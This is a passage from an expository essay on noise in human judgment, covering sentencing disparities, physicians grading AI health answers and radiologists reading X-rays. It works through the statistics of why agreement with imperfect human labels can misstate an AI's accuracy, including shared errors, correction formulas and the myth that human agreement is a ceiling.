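Clancy and colleagues attribute the 34% partly to judges reacting differently to the same case and partly to features of a case that matter more in combination, which all the judges might agree about. But their published sums of squares imply that the 45% already covers every difference between the 16 cases' average sentences. If so, the whole 34% is pattern noise of one kind or the other, and it exceeds level noise. The order reverses for time under supervision, where the judges' overall tendencies explained 55% of the variation and interactions 44%.

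No judge in the study sentenced the same offender twice, so the study cannot fully separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. It does show that some of the pattern noise is stable. Judges' different reactions to the type of offense, bank robbery or fraud, account for 11.7 of the 34 points, whereas each feature of a case would account for only about 2 points if the interactions were purely random. The offender's criminal record accounts for 4.8 points, and the remaining features are close to what chance would produce.

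Asking people the same question twice directly reveals occasion noise. Dlugos and colleagues summarize a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 surgical cases on more than one occasion. The surgeons reversed at least 10% of their answers in 17 of the cases, and at least 20% in 12.

Occasion noise also limits agreement between people who think alike. Doherty and colleagues use a formula from an older line of research on judgment:

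$$r \approx G \times R_1 \times R_2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two people's judgments, $G$ measures how similarly they weigh the evidence, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how consistently each of them applies their own weights. In a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates, consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers weighed the evidence identically and each had the top consistency of 0.70, their judgments would correlate at only 0.49. These consistency scores may overstate occasion noise, because a manager who reliably follows a rule that the statistical model leaves out will look inconsistent.

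### Physicians grading AI answers

The same approach applies to the human verdicts that evaluators use to score AI. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions. In the part they studied, 186 physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether AI responses met particular criteria, such as asking for needed information. Each case pairs one response with one criterion. The physicians made 60,896 judgments of 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

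| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is level noise, and it is small. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share isn't noise, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the method.

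Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual case. Even if every grader sees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference still goes into the residual.

Their figures allow a rough correction. Two graders of the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the noise variance is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so noise of all kinds makes up about 60% of it. After subtracting level noise, pattern and occasion noise together account for a little under 60%, and differences between responses that the graders agreed on account for more than 20%.

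We cannot use the data to divide that 60% any further. No physician graded the same case twice, so a split could reflect a lasting difference of opinion or a verdict that one physician would have reversed the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could be 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on how often pathologists contradict their own earlier readings of breast biopsies, a very different task. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so when they split, there was no majority to show which of them was unusual, let alone which was wrong.

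The causes are clearer in a smaller set of 8,526 cases, because in a separate exercise physicians had labeled the health questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question left out information, but real medical ambiguity made almost no difference. A plausible explanation is that graders fill the gap with different assumptions about the patient. If so, more complete case files would remove some of the disagreement that now looks like the graders' fault. But the effect is limited, because the labels for missing information and medical ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

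The comparison also does not adjust for the criterion being judged. Physicians disagreed most (30.0%) in the group of criteria about seeking context, which probably apply more often when information is missing, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between criteria. The result about medical ambiguity does not show how often physicians disagree about treatment, because they judged only whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians could favor different treatments and still agree that the AI was right to call the evidence uncertain.

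### Is the variation error?

Noise is *unwanted* variability, so not all disagreement counts as noise. Sibony's standard example, quoted in McKinsey Quarterly, is that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. But Kahneman tells Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Many official decisions fall between these two cases, because there is no hidden fact to discover but people strongly expect equal treatment.

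Doherty and colleagues object to the name "stable pattern noise" for this reason. Researchers in their field call the same thing a judgment policy, and it reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy often come from "honest differences of opinion", so people should examine them before trying to remove them. Their evidence that policies are real includes an experiment in which accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to each feature of a job. When 11 of the students later looked at the weights of all 40 participants, seven picked out their own.

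The sentencing data also fit this view. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what their sentences were meant to achieve, such as deterring others, rehabilitating the offender or keeping the offender off the streets. A majority named the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. A judge who wants to deter fraud and a judge who wants to rehabilitate the fraudster may give very different sentences without either making a mistake.

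A second argument for discretion is that fixed rules ignore the details of a case. It came up in the 1980s, when Congress responded to evidence of disparity with mandatory sentencing guidelines. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, which reprints long passages from *Noise*, includes an objection from the law professor Kate Stith and the judge José Cabranes, who argued that justice requires a judgment that "takes account of the complexities of the individual case". Most judges seem to have sympathized. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, 75% of federal judges preferred the new arrangement and 3% the old one.

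Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reply with evidence of how judges used their discretion. Crystal Yang, a law professor at Harvard, studied the sentences of nearly 400,000 defendants. Under the mandatory guidelines, relatively harsh judges gave sentences 2.8 months longer than average judges did. Once the guidelines became advisory, that gap doubled, and the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants convicted of the same crimes also grew significantly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that rules are not always better than discretion, and they would choose between them by comparing the burden of making decisions with the harm from the errors that follow.

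This is a good answer for level noise. A judge who is harsher than other judges across a similar caseload is not responding to the complexities of individual cases. Occasion noise is even harder to defend, since no theory of justice supports a longer sentence because the day was hot. But the answer is much weaker against Doherty and colleagues' objection, because stable pattern noise may be the largest of the three kinds and is the most likely to contain reasonable disagreement. A noise audit can measure the size of stable pattern noise but cannot separate the reasonable disagreement from the mistakes.

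The error equation doesn't help with this, because it requires a correct answer. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's critical review of the book, quotes Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's admission that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", and asks how there can be error in sentencing if no sentence is the true one. They can still call the variation unfair, since two people in the same position should not get different sentences because they had different judges. That is a sound argument against leaving sentences to chance, but it isn't evidence that either sentence was wrong. Likewise, when an AI and a human disagree on such a case, neither has necessarily made an error.

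*Prospect* also questions whether reducing noise is always an improvement when there is a correct answer. If the three adjudicators in the compensation example all moved to their average of 60, the mean squared error would fall from 166.7 to 100, but the one who had been exactly right would now be wrong. An AI would then agree with all three by saying 60 and with none of them by giving the correct answer, 50.

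Whether that counts as progress depends on how much harm each error does, and squaring penalizes an answer that is 10 too high as much as one that is 10 too low. The book mentions a company estimating an elevator's maximum load, where guessing too low is costly but guessing too high could be catastrophic. Suppose the true limit is 50 and three engineers estimate 50, 60 and 70. Two of these estimates are dangerous, but if the engineers all settle on 60, all three are dangerous.

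## What can an agreement rate reveal about whether the AI is correct?

There may be no single right prison sentence for a crime, but many other decisions do have a right answer. A patient has cancer or doesn't, even if nobody can be sure at the time. When a case has a right answer and only two possible verdicts, we can calculate how often an AI is correct from how often it agrees with a human, how accurate the human is, and how often both are wrong about the same case.

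### If the AI and the human err independently

Suppose a human is right on a share $h$ of cases and an AI is right on a share $q$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on a case that the human got wrong than on any other. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. The agreement rate $a$ is therefore:

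$$a = hq + (1-h)(1-q)$$

If the human is right 80% of the time, a perfect AI will agree with the human on 80% of cases. An AI that is right 90% of the time will agree on 74%, because both will be right on 72% of cases and both wrong on 2%. An AI that is right 80% of the time will agree on 68%. Scoring by agreement therefore marks the perfect AI wrong on the fifth of cases that the human got wrong.

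*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. Its human raters are right on 80% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. An AI with 99% accuracy would agree with one of these raters only 74% of the time.

Rearranging the formula shows how agreement changes with accuracy:

$$a = (1-h) + (2h-1)\,q$$

Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy raises agreement by $2h-1$ points, where $h$ is the human's accuracy. The increase is 0.6 points when the human is right 80% of the time and zero when the human is right half the time. Dorner and Hardt (2024) derive the same factor for the gap between two systems in *Don't Label Twice*.

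As long as the human does better than a coin flip, the more accurate AI still has the higher expected score. But the gap in scores is smaller than the gap in accuracy, so an evaluator needs more cases to detect it. The table assumes that one AI is right 90% of the time and another 85%, that all errors are independent, and that both AIs decide the same cases. It shows roughly how many cases would give the better AI a 95% chance of scoring higher.

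| Human accuracy | Expected gap in agreement | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 240 |
| 90% | 4 points | 370 |
| 80% | 3 points | 660 |
| 70% | 2 points | 1,490 |
| 60% | 1 point | 5,950 |

The number of cases needed to tell which of two AIs is more often correct grows roughly with $1/(2h-1)^2$, where $h$ is the probability that the human decision is right. With 101 cases, the size of the radiotherapy study, and humans who are right 80% of the time, the better AI would have the higher agreement rate only about 70% of the time.

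### If they share errors

The formula changes once the AI and the human can be wrong about the same cases. Let $s$ be the share of all cases on which both are wrong, and $d$ the share on which only the AI is wrong. The AI matches the human on every case the human got right except $d$, and on none of the cases the human got wrong except $s$:

$$a = h - d + s$$

The AI is wrong on $d + s$ of the cases, so its accuracy is $q = 1 - d - s$. The first equation gives $d = h - a + s$, and substituting this into the second gives:

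$$q = 1 - h + a - 2s$$

An evaluator who knows the agreement rate and the human's accuracy still doesn't know $s$, the rate of shared errors. With those two figures fixed, each extra percentage point of shared errors lowers the AI's accuracy by two points. One point is lost on the shared errors themselves. Because these count as agreement, the AI must also be wrong on an equal number of cases that the human got right for the agreement rate to stay the same, which lowers its accuracy by another point.

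The possible values of $s$ set the limits on the AI's accuracy. Shared errors cannot exceed the human's errors, $1-h$, or the total agreement, $a$. They cannot be below zero, and they cannot be below $a-h$, because $d$ would then be negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives:

$$|a+h-1| \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-|a-h|$$

Resnick and colleagues describe the two extremes for an AI that agrees 90% of the time with labels that are 90% accurate. If the AI repeats none of the labels' errors, it is right on every case. If it repeats all of them, it is also wrong on the 10% of cases where it disagrees with the labels, so its accuracy is 80%. The bounds give the same range, since |0.9 + 0.9 − 1| is 0.8 and 1 − |0.9 − 0.9| is 1.

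For a human who is right 80% of the time, the ranges are wide:

| Agreement rate | AI accuracy if errors are independent | Possible AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 40% to 80% |
| 68% | 80% | 48% to 88% |
| 74% | 90% | 54% to 94% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% to 100% |
| 90% | Impossible | 70% to 90% |
| 100% | Impossible | 80% |

A perfect AI would agree with this human exactly 80% of the time, because the human is right 80% of the time. Above 80%, more agreement lowers the highest accuracy the AI could have. If the AI's errors are independent of the human's, its expected agreement rate is at most 80%, so a higher rate on a large sample is evidence that they share errors.

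The bounds also imply that the AI's accuracy cannot differ from the human's by more than the disagreement rate, $1-a$. This is true for any number of possible verdicts, because when the AI and the human give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong. In the telehealth study that Doctronic cited as evidence of accuracy, the AI's treatment plans aligned with the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. If aligned plans are equally good and 90% of the clinicians' plans were right, then between 89.2% and 90.8% of the AI's plans were right. If 70% of the clinicians' were right, the range for the AI is 69.2% to 70.8%.

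The agreement rate does not reveal the human's accuracy either, and adding more AIs doesn't solve this. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove that if AI agents all see the cases through the same representation, their outputs alone cannot distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, no matter how many agents there are.

### When the worse AI scores higher

Shared errors can make a less accurate AI score higher on agreement. Suppose a human decides 100 cases and gets 80 right. One AI is always right. Another repeats all 20 of the human's errors and makes 10 more of its own. The first AI agrees with the human in 80 cases, while the second agrees in 90 but is right in only 70.

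| | AI that is always right | AI that repeats the human's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 70 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Agreement with the human | 80% | 90% |

Dorner and Hardt show that when label errors favor the worse system strongly enough, the chance of picking the better one falls toward zero as the number of cases grows.

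It doesn't take an extreme example to reverse a ranking. The accuracy formula implies that the difference in accuracy between two AIs is:

$$q_1 - q_2 = (a_1 - a_2) - 2(s_1 - s_2)$$

If one AI's rate of agreement with the humans is 4 percentage points higher than another's, but the share of cases in which it makes the same error as they do is 3 points higher, its accuracy is 2 points lower.

Dorner and Hardt expect such reversals to be unusual. In their model, the better system keeps its lead as long as the labels are at least as accurate on the cases only it gets right as on the cases only the worse system gets right. They point out that good systems tend to err on difficult cases, where humans also make more mistakes. They mention one exception, a worse system trained on part of the test set. Their argument is persuasive when two systems differ mainly in skill, but much less so when they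 differ in how closely they imitate the people who supplied the labels.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the reference standard makes mistakes. They took multiple-choice questions with known answers and scored language models against the answers of another model, the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A human judge who shares errors with the AI being tested would distort the AI's score in the same way.

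Errors in human labels have also changed a real ranking. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in POPE, a benchmark that asks AI models whether particular objects appear in images. Ranked by F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B were among the best models on the original labels but dropped to the bottom on the corrected ones. Label errors can therefore determine which model ranks highest, but this result doesn't show that those two models had learned the annotators' mistakes.

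### Why an AI might repeat human errors

Developers often train an AI on human verdicts and then test it on verdicts from the same people or process. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that if one mechanism labeled all the data, high accuracy on the test set may show only that the AI has fitted "the systematic noise". *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment that put the same labeling errors into the training and validation data. The models still appeared to perform well when as many as 25% of the labels were wrong.

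This problem mostly concerns systematic errors. If doctors routinely overlook a disease in young patients, an AI can learn to overlook it too, but it can't learn which file a tired doctor will misread. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the first kind of error bias and the second occasion noise, and an AI can learn bias from its training verdicts more easily. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that researchers too often treat labeling errors as random, when many arise from ambiguous cases or from annotators' systematic tendencies.

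An AI can also become more accurate than the verdicts it learned from. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) found that labels from users' feedback contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when the filters were trained on labels from the same source. Scoring such a filter by its agreement with users would count many of the users' errors against it.

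An AI and a human can make the same mistake even without copying. If a tumor doesn't show on a scan, both will probably miss it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could make both more accurate or less accurate. The people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so inattention and guessing do not fully explain the errors.

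### How much do AI and human errors overlap?

Measuring the overlap requires cases with known answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 of them from eight datasets, on tasks such as detecting deception and recognizing unsafe plans. They compared Anthropic's Sonnet model with the most common answer from groups of three people. The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

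| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was wrong on 59% of the questions that the people got wrong, but on only 20% of those they got right. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions instead of 22%. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the people's errors and 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found difficult, so the overlap may differ on easier ones.

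Suppose every question had had only two possible answers. Sonnet and the people would have agreed on 71.8% of them. Solving the independence formula for $q$ would give Sonnet an accuracy of 137%, when its true accuracy was 65.3%. The bounds would include the true figure, but they would run from 34% to 91%.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) also found partial overlap when it tested whether people and AI models could recognize synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between a human's correctness and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models.

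Some researchers measure the overlap in errors by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each adjudicator was right, rather than to the verdicts. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains that this removes the agreement expected from the adjudicators' accuracy alone, so the result is zero when their errors are independent. In image recognition, *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for humans and models.

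Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether AI and physicians make the same mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that when language models failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of cases. But in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misdiagnosed four of 40 cases, and all four were among the 17 that most of the senior physicians also misdiagnosed. If the model's four errors had fallen on cases at random, the chance of this would be about 3%. Four errors are too few to estimate the overlap, but they suggest that the model and physicians both get the hardest cases wrong.

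The overlap in errors probably grows when humans see the AI's suggestions before they decide. In Shi and colleagues' data, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. People who first saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of them. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Still, the result is a reason for caution about agreement scores from arrangements like Utah's prescription pilot, where physicians see the AI's recommendation first.

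### Correcting the score for human error

If errors really are independent and the evaluator knows how accurate the humans are, the original formula can be solved for the AI's accuracy:

$$q = \frac{a+h-1}{2h-1}$$

If an AI agrees 74% of the time with humans who are right 80% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 0.54 / 0.6, or 90%. Lam and Stork developed this kind of correction in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (2003). They also calculated how many imperfectly labeled cases are as useful for measuring accuracy as one correctly labeled case, and found that the number can be "surprisingly low". For an AI with 90% accuracy, the formula above implies about 1.7 cases if the labels are 95% accurate, and about six if they are 80% accurate.

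The correction is sensitive to the figure for human accuracy. Entering 75% instead of 80% raises the AI's estimated accuracy from 90% to 98%, while entering 85% lowers it to 84%.

Shared errors are a bigger problem because they can make a flawed AI look perfect. Suppose the humans are right 80% of the time. The AI repeats half of their errors, and it alone is wrong on another 10% of all cases. The AI is then right on 80% of cases and agrees with the humans on 80%, but the correction puts its accuracy at 100%. Resnick and colleagues argue that it isn't safe to make any strong assumption about how AI and human errors are related, because AIs may rely on different features from people or process them differently.

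Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test against an older one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, notes that corrections for the older test's errors, dating back to 1966, assume that the two tests err independently among sick people and among healthy people. This assumption is often implausible, for instance when both tests use a nasal swab. Without assuming independence, Obradović calculates the full range of accuracies that fit the data.

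One example is BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, which its manufacturer compared with laboratory PCR tests. BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Obradović assumes that PCR itself finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. BinaxNOW therefore found 84.6% of that 90%, or 76.1% of all infections. If it missed every infection that PCR missed, its true miss rate was 23.9%. It might have caught a few of them, but its miss rate based on the data was still at least 20%, so measuring its agreement with PCR made it look more accurate than it was.

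A common alternative is to recheck only the cases on which the AI and the human disagree. Even a flawless recheck would overstate the AI's accuracy, because it would find the errors that only the AI made, $d$, but miss the shared errors, $s$. The estimated accuracy would be $1-d$, when the true accuracy is $1-d-s$. In the ranking example, the AI that was right 70% of the time would score 90%.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with human annotators. Many of the apparent AI errors were the annotators' mistakes, and correcting them would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The study calls that conclusion premature because the annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

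*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulates both distortions with human coders who are each right 80% of the time. In one simulation of 100 documents, an AI found 77% of the relevant ones. Scored against the coders' combined labels, it appeared to find only 63%, and a perfect recheck of the disagreements raised that figure to 79%.

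To estimate how often the AI and the humans make the same error, an evaluator has to check some of the cases on which they agree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes selecting cases for human coding, and some of those for further adjudication, with known probabilities. The evaluator can then weight the adjudicated cases to represent the rest, even if humans and AI both make more errors on hard cases. The method depends on the final adjudication being correct. The true answers were known by construction in the study's synthetic data, but its test on real Wikipedia comments used a reference panel's verdicts in their place.

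## Does agreeing with humans as often as they agree with each other make an AI as good as a human?

An easier way to interpret an agreement score is to compare it with the human baseline, the rate at which humans agree with one another on the same cases. If the two rates match, evaluators often conclude that the AI has reached human level. Utah made this kind of comparison between Doctronic's AI and clinicians.

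The formula for the difference in accuracy between two AIs shows what the conclusion assumes. Put a second human in place of the second AI, and let both humans be right on a share $h$ of cases with two possible verdicts:

$$q - h = (a_{AI} - a_H) - 2(s_{AI} - s_H)$$

Here $q$ is the AI's accuracy, $a_{AI}$ is how often it agrees with a human, and $a_H$ is how often two humans agree. The AI and a human are both wrong on a share $s_{AI}$ of cases, and two humans are both wrong on a share $s_H$. When $a_{AI}$ equals $a_H$, the first bracket is zero. The AI is then as accurate as the humans only if $s_{AI}$ equals $s_H$, meaning that it and a human are both wrong as often as two humans are.

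For example, two doctors who are each right 80% of the time, and both wrong on 10% of cases, will agree with each other 80% of the time. All three AIs below also agree with a doctor 80% of the time:

| Cases on which the AI and the doctor are both wrong | AI accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% |

The comparison can also go wrong if the evaluator measures the two rates differently. Suppose three humans and an AI are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases. But the AI matches the humans' majority label on 74%, because the majority is right more often than one person. Each human matches it on 84%, because the majority includes their own vote. Comparing the AI's 74% with the humans' 68% would make the AI look better than the humans, but comparing it with their 84% would make it look worse.

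### The baseline is not a ceiling

An AI can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other. Two humans who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of cases if their errors are independent, but an AI that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%. Many researchers have nevertheless treated the rate at which humans agree with each other as the highest score an AI could reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal articles, university lectures and slides by the writers of a well-known textbook.

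Real systems have also beaten the baseline. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems across six papers. Richie and colleagues worry that researchers give up on useful data too early because they believe in a ceiling. In 2015, for instance, researchers justified the expense of a new word-similarity dataset partly by saying that AI had already reached the agreement ceiling on older ones.

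Richie and colleagues ran simulations to find out when an AI can beat the baseline. In the first, each case was a single number, and a higher number made an annotator more likely to answer "yes". Two simulated annotators each labeled the same 100 test cases. They also split 1,000 training cases evenly between them, and a simple statistical model learned from those labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.58.

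The model agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other because it was consistent. If annotators answer "yes" to a case 70% of the time, two of them will agree on it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers "yes" to that case will agree with each of them 70% of the time.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave one annotator a lower threshold for "yes" than the other, varied how erratic the annotators were, hid some relevant information from the model, and in half of the settings made the model's verdicts random too. The model still beat the baseline in 46 of 54 settings. In all eight failures, it lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them its verdicts were also random. Differences between the annotators' thresholds widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer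 to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

This settles the question of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the model was better at the task, because the simulated cases had no correct answers apart from the annotators' own tendencies.

### Beating the baseline with the popular verdict

An AI doesn't need to know the right answer to beat the baseline. It only needs to give the verdict that most humans would give. If a share $p$ of humans would give the popular verdict on some case, the AI agrees with a random human with probability $p$, while two random humans agree with probability:

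$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The rate at which humans agree with each other is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it cannot exceed $p$ when $p$ is at least one half. With $p$ at 80%, the humans agree with each other 68% of the time and the AI agrees with them 80% of the time. The AI that was always right had the same figures, but here the popular verdict could be wrong every time.

An AI that ignores the cases can sometimes agree with humans as often as they agree with each other. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two sets of committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, and an AI that rejected every paper would have agreed with them on 77.3% on average. The same is nearly true of HealthBench, a dataset of physicians' verdicts on AI answers to health questions. Two physicians agree about 78% of the time. The variance of their verdicts implies that about 76% of the verdicts are the same, so an automated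 grader that always gave the more common verdict would agree with physicians almost as often as they agree with each other, within two or three percentage points.

Kappa would detect an AI that ignores the cases, but it would not detect one that reads each case and predicts the most common verdict, even when that verdict is a widely shared mistake.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that a weak AI can look like an expert when the humans who supply the reference standard disagree. They begin with a model based on coin tosses, which assumes that if three of five doctors say an X-ray shows some condition, another doctor has a 60% chance of saying so too. On such cases, that doctor's expected score against the majority label is 60%, while random guessing has an expected score of 50%.

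Under the model, anyone who votes with the same probabilities as the panel is very unlikely to score well when the panel is closely split. If 100 cases each divide doctors 60–40, a doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of them. That chance rises to 99% if the cases divide doctors 90–10.

F1 also depends on how common the condition is. If the majority label is positive in a share $m$ of cases, and $p$ is the chance of matching it, the expected F1 is roughly:

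$$F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

When $p$ is 90%, that gives 0.90 if 50% of cases are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Five radiologists had independently marked each image for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority verdict was the reference standard. Three other radiologists had read the same images. Four AI models also read them: GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro, 3 and 3.1).

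When the five reference radiologists were unanimous, the other three had an average F1 of 0.89 on findings present in at least a tenth of the images, and 0.71 on all nine findings. When the panel split 3–2, the other three had an average F1 of 0.55. Their accuracy, which isn't distorted by a finding's rarity as F1 is, fell from 95% to 63%, close to the 60% the coin-toss model predicts. The average gap in F1 between humans and AI was near zero on the 3–2 cases and generally larger on the unanimous ones.

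| Finding | Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

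An average over all the images can hide the difference. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' overall F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, which looks like human-level performance. Elangovan and colleagues point out that earlier studies using this dataset reported expert-level results based on similar figures, 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

Split cases can also reverse the ranking of AI models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 cases, but Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

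The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most convincing. Five radiologists are unlikely to all be wrong about whether a tube is there, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 each contradicted them on 28% of the images. The result for enlarged hearts is much weaker than it looks because only about six of the 162 unanimous images were positive.

Selecting cases on which radiologists are unanimous also selects mostly for cases they find easy, so we should expect other radiologists to do well on them. If an AI could see a tumor that no radiologist can, its correct verdict would count as an error in the group of cases that the evaluator trusts most. That seems unlikely to explain the errors on tubes and pacemakers, but it could matter for subtler findings. Elangovan and colleagues also reanalyzed about 200,000 mammograms, but there the "human" score came from the same doctors who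 supplied the reference standard, so it was 100% by construction whenever those doctors agreed.

Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance explains why AI sometimes beats the human baseline when agreement is low. They calculate that a score on 100 cases with a 60–40 split will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time, so either the AI or the humans could score higher. Chance could explain the result from a single small dataset, but not the simulations by Richie and colleagues, where the model scored higher on average over many runs. The coin-toss model describes someone who votes as the panel members do. An AI that can tell which answer most radiologists favor, and always gives that answer, should score higher than such a person.

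### An automated peer reviewer

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. The researchers also built an automated reviewer to judge those papers. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The researchers compared its decisions with those of the ICLR conference and concluded that it performs on par with human reviewers.

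Their main evidence is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| | Humans (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2017–2024) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
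| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |

On the 2025 papers, which are too recent to have been in the AI's training data, its balanced accuracy equals the humans', even though its two error rates are the reverse of theirs. The humans rejected about half of the papers that another committee accepted, while the AI accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. At its error rates, the AI would have accepted about 66% of the 2025 sample, whereas ICLR accepted 44%.

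The automated reviewer also had lower plain accuracy than the humans, and on the 2017–2024 papers it was no more accurate than an AI that rejected everything, which would get 65%. Yamada and colleagues report that it beat the humans on F1, scoring 0.62 and 0.67 against the humans' 0.49. But F1 is higher when more of the papers deserve acceptance, and the ICLR samples had a larger share of accepted papers than the humans' sample. An AI that accepted every paper would also have beaten the humans, with an F1 of about 0.52 on the older papers and 0.61 on the newer ones.

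Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that publishes all its decisions. The reviewer may still be useful for comparing versions of the AI Scientist, which was their main purpose, because a lenient reviewer can rank papers well. But they validated it on human-written papers, and AI-written papers may have different faults.

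### Seven raters and a very low baseline

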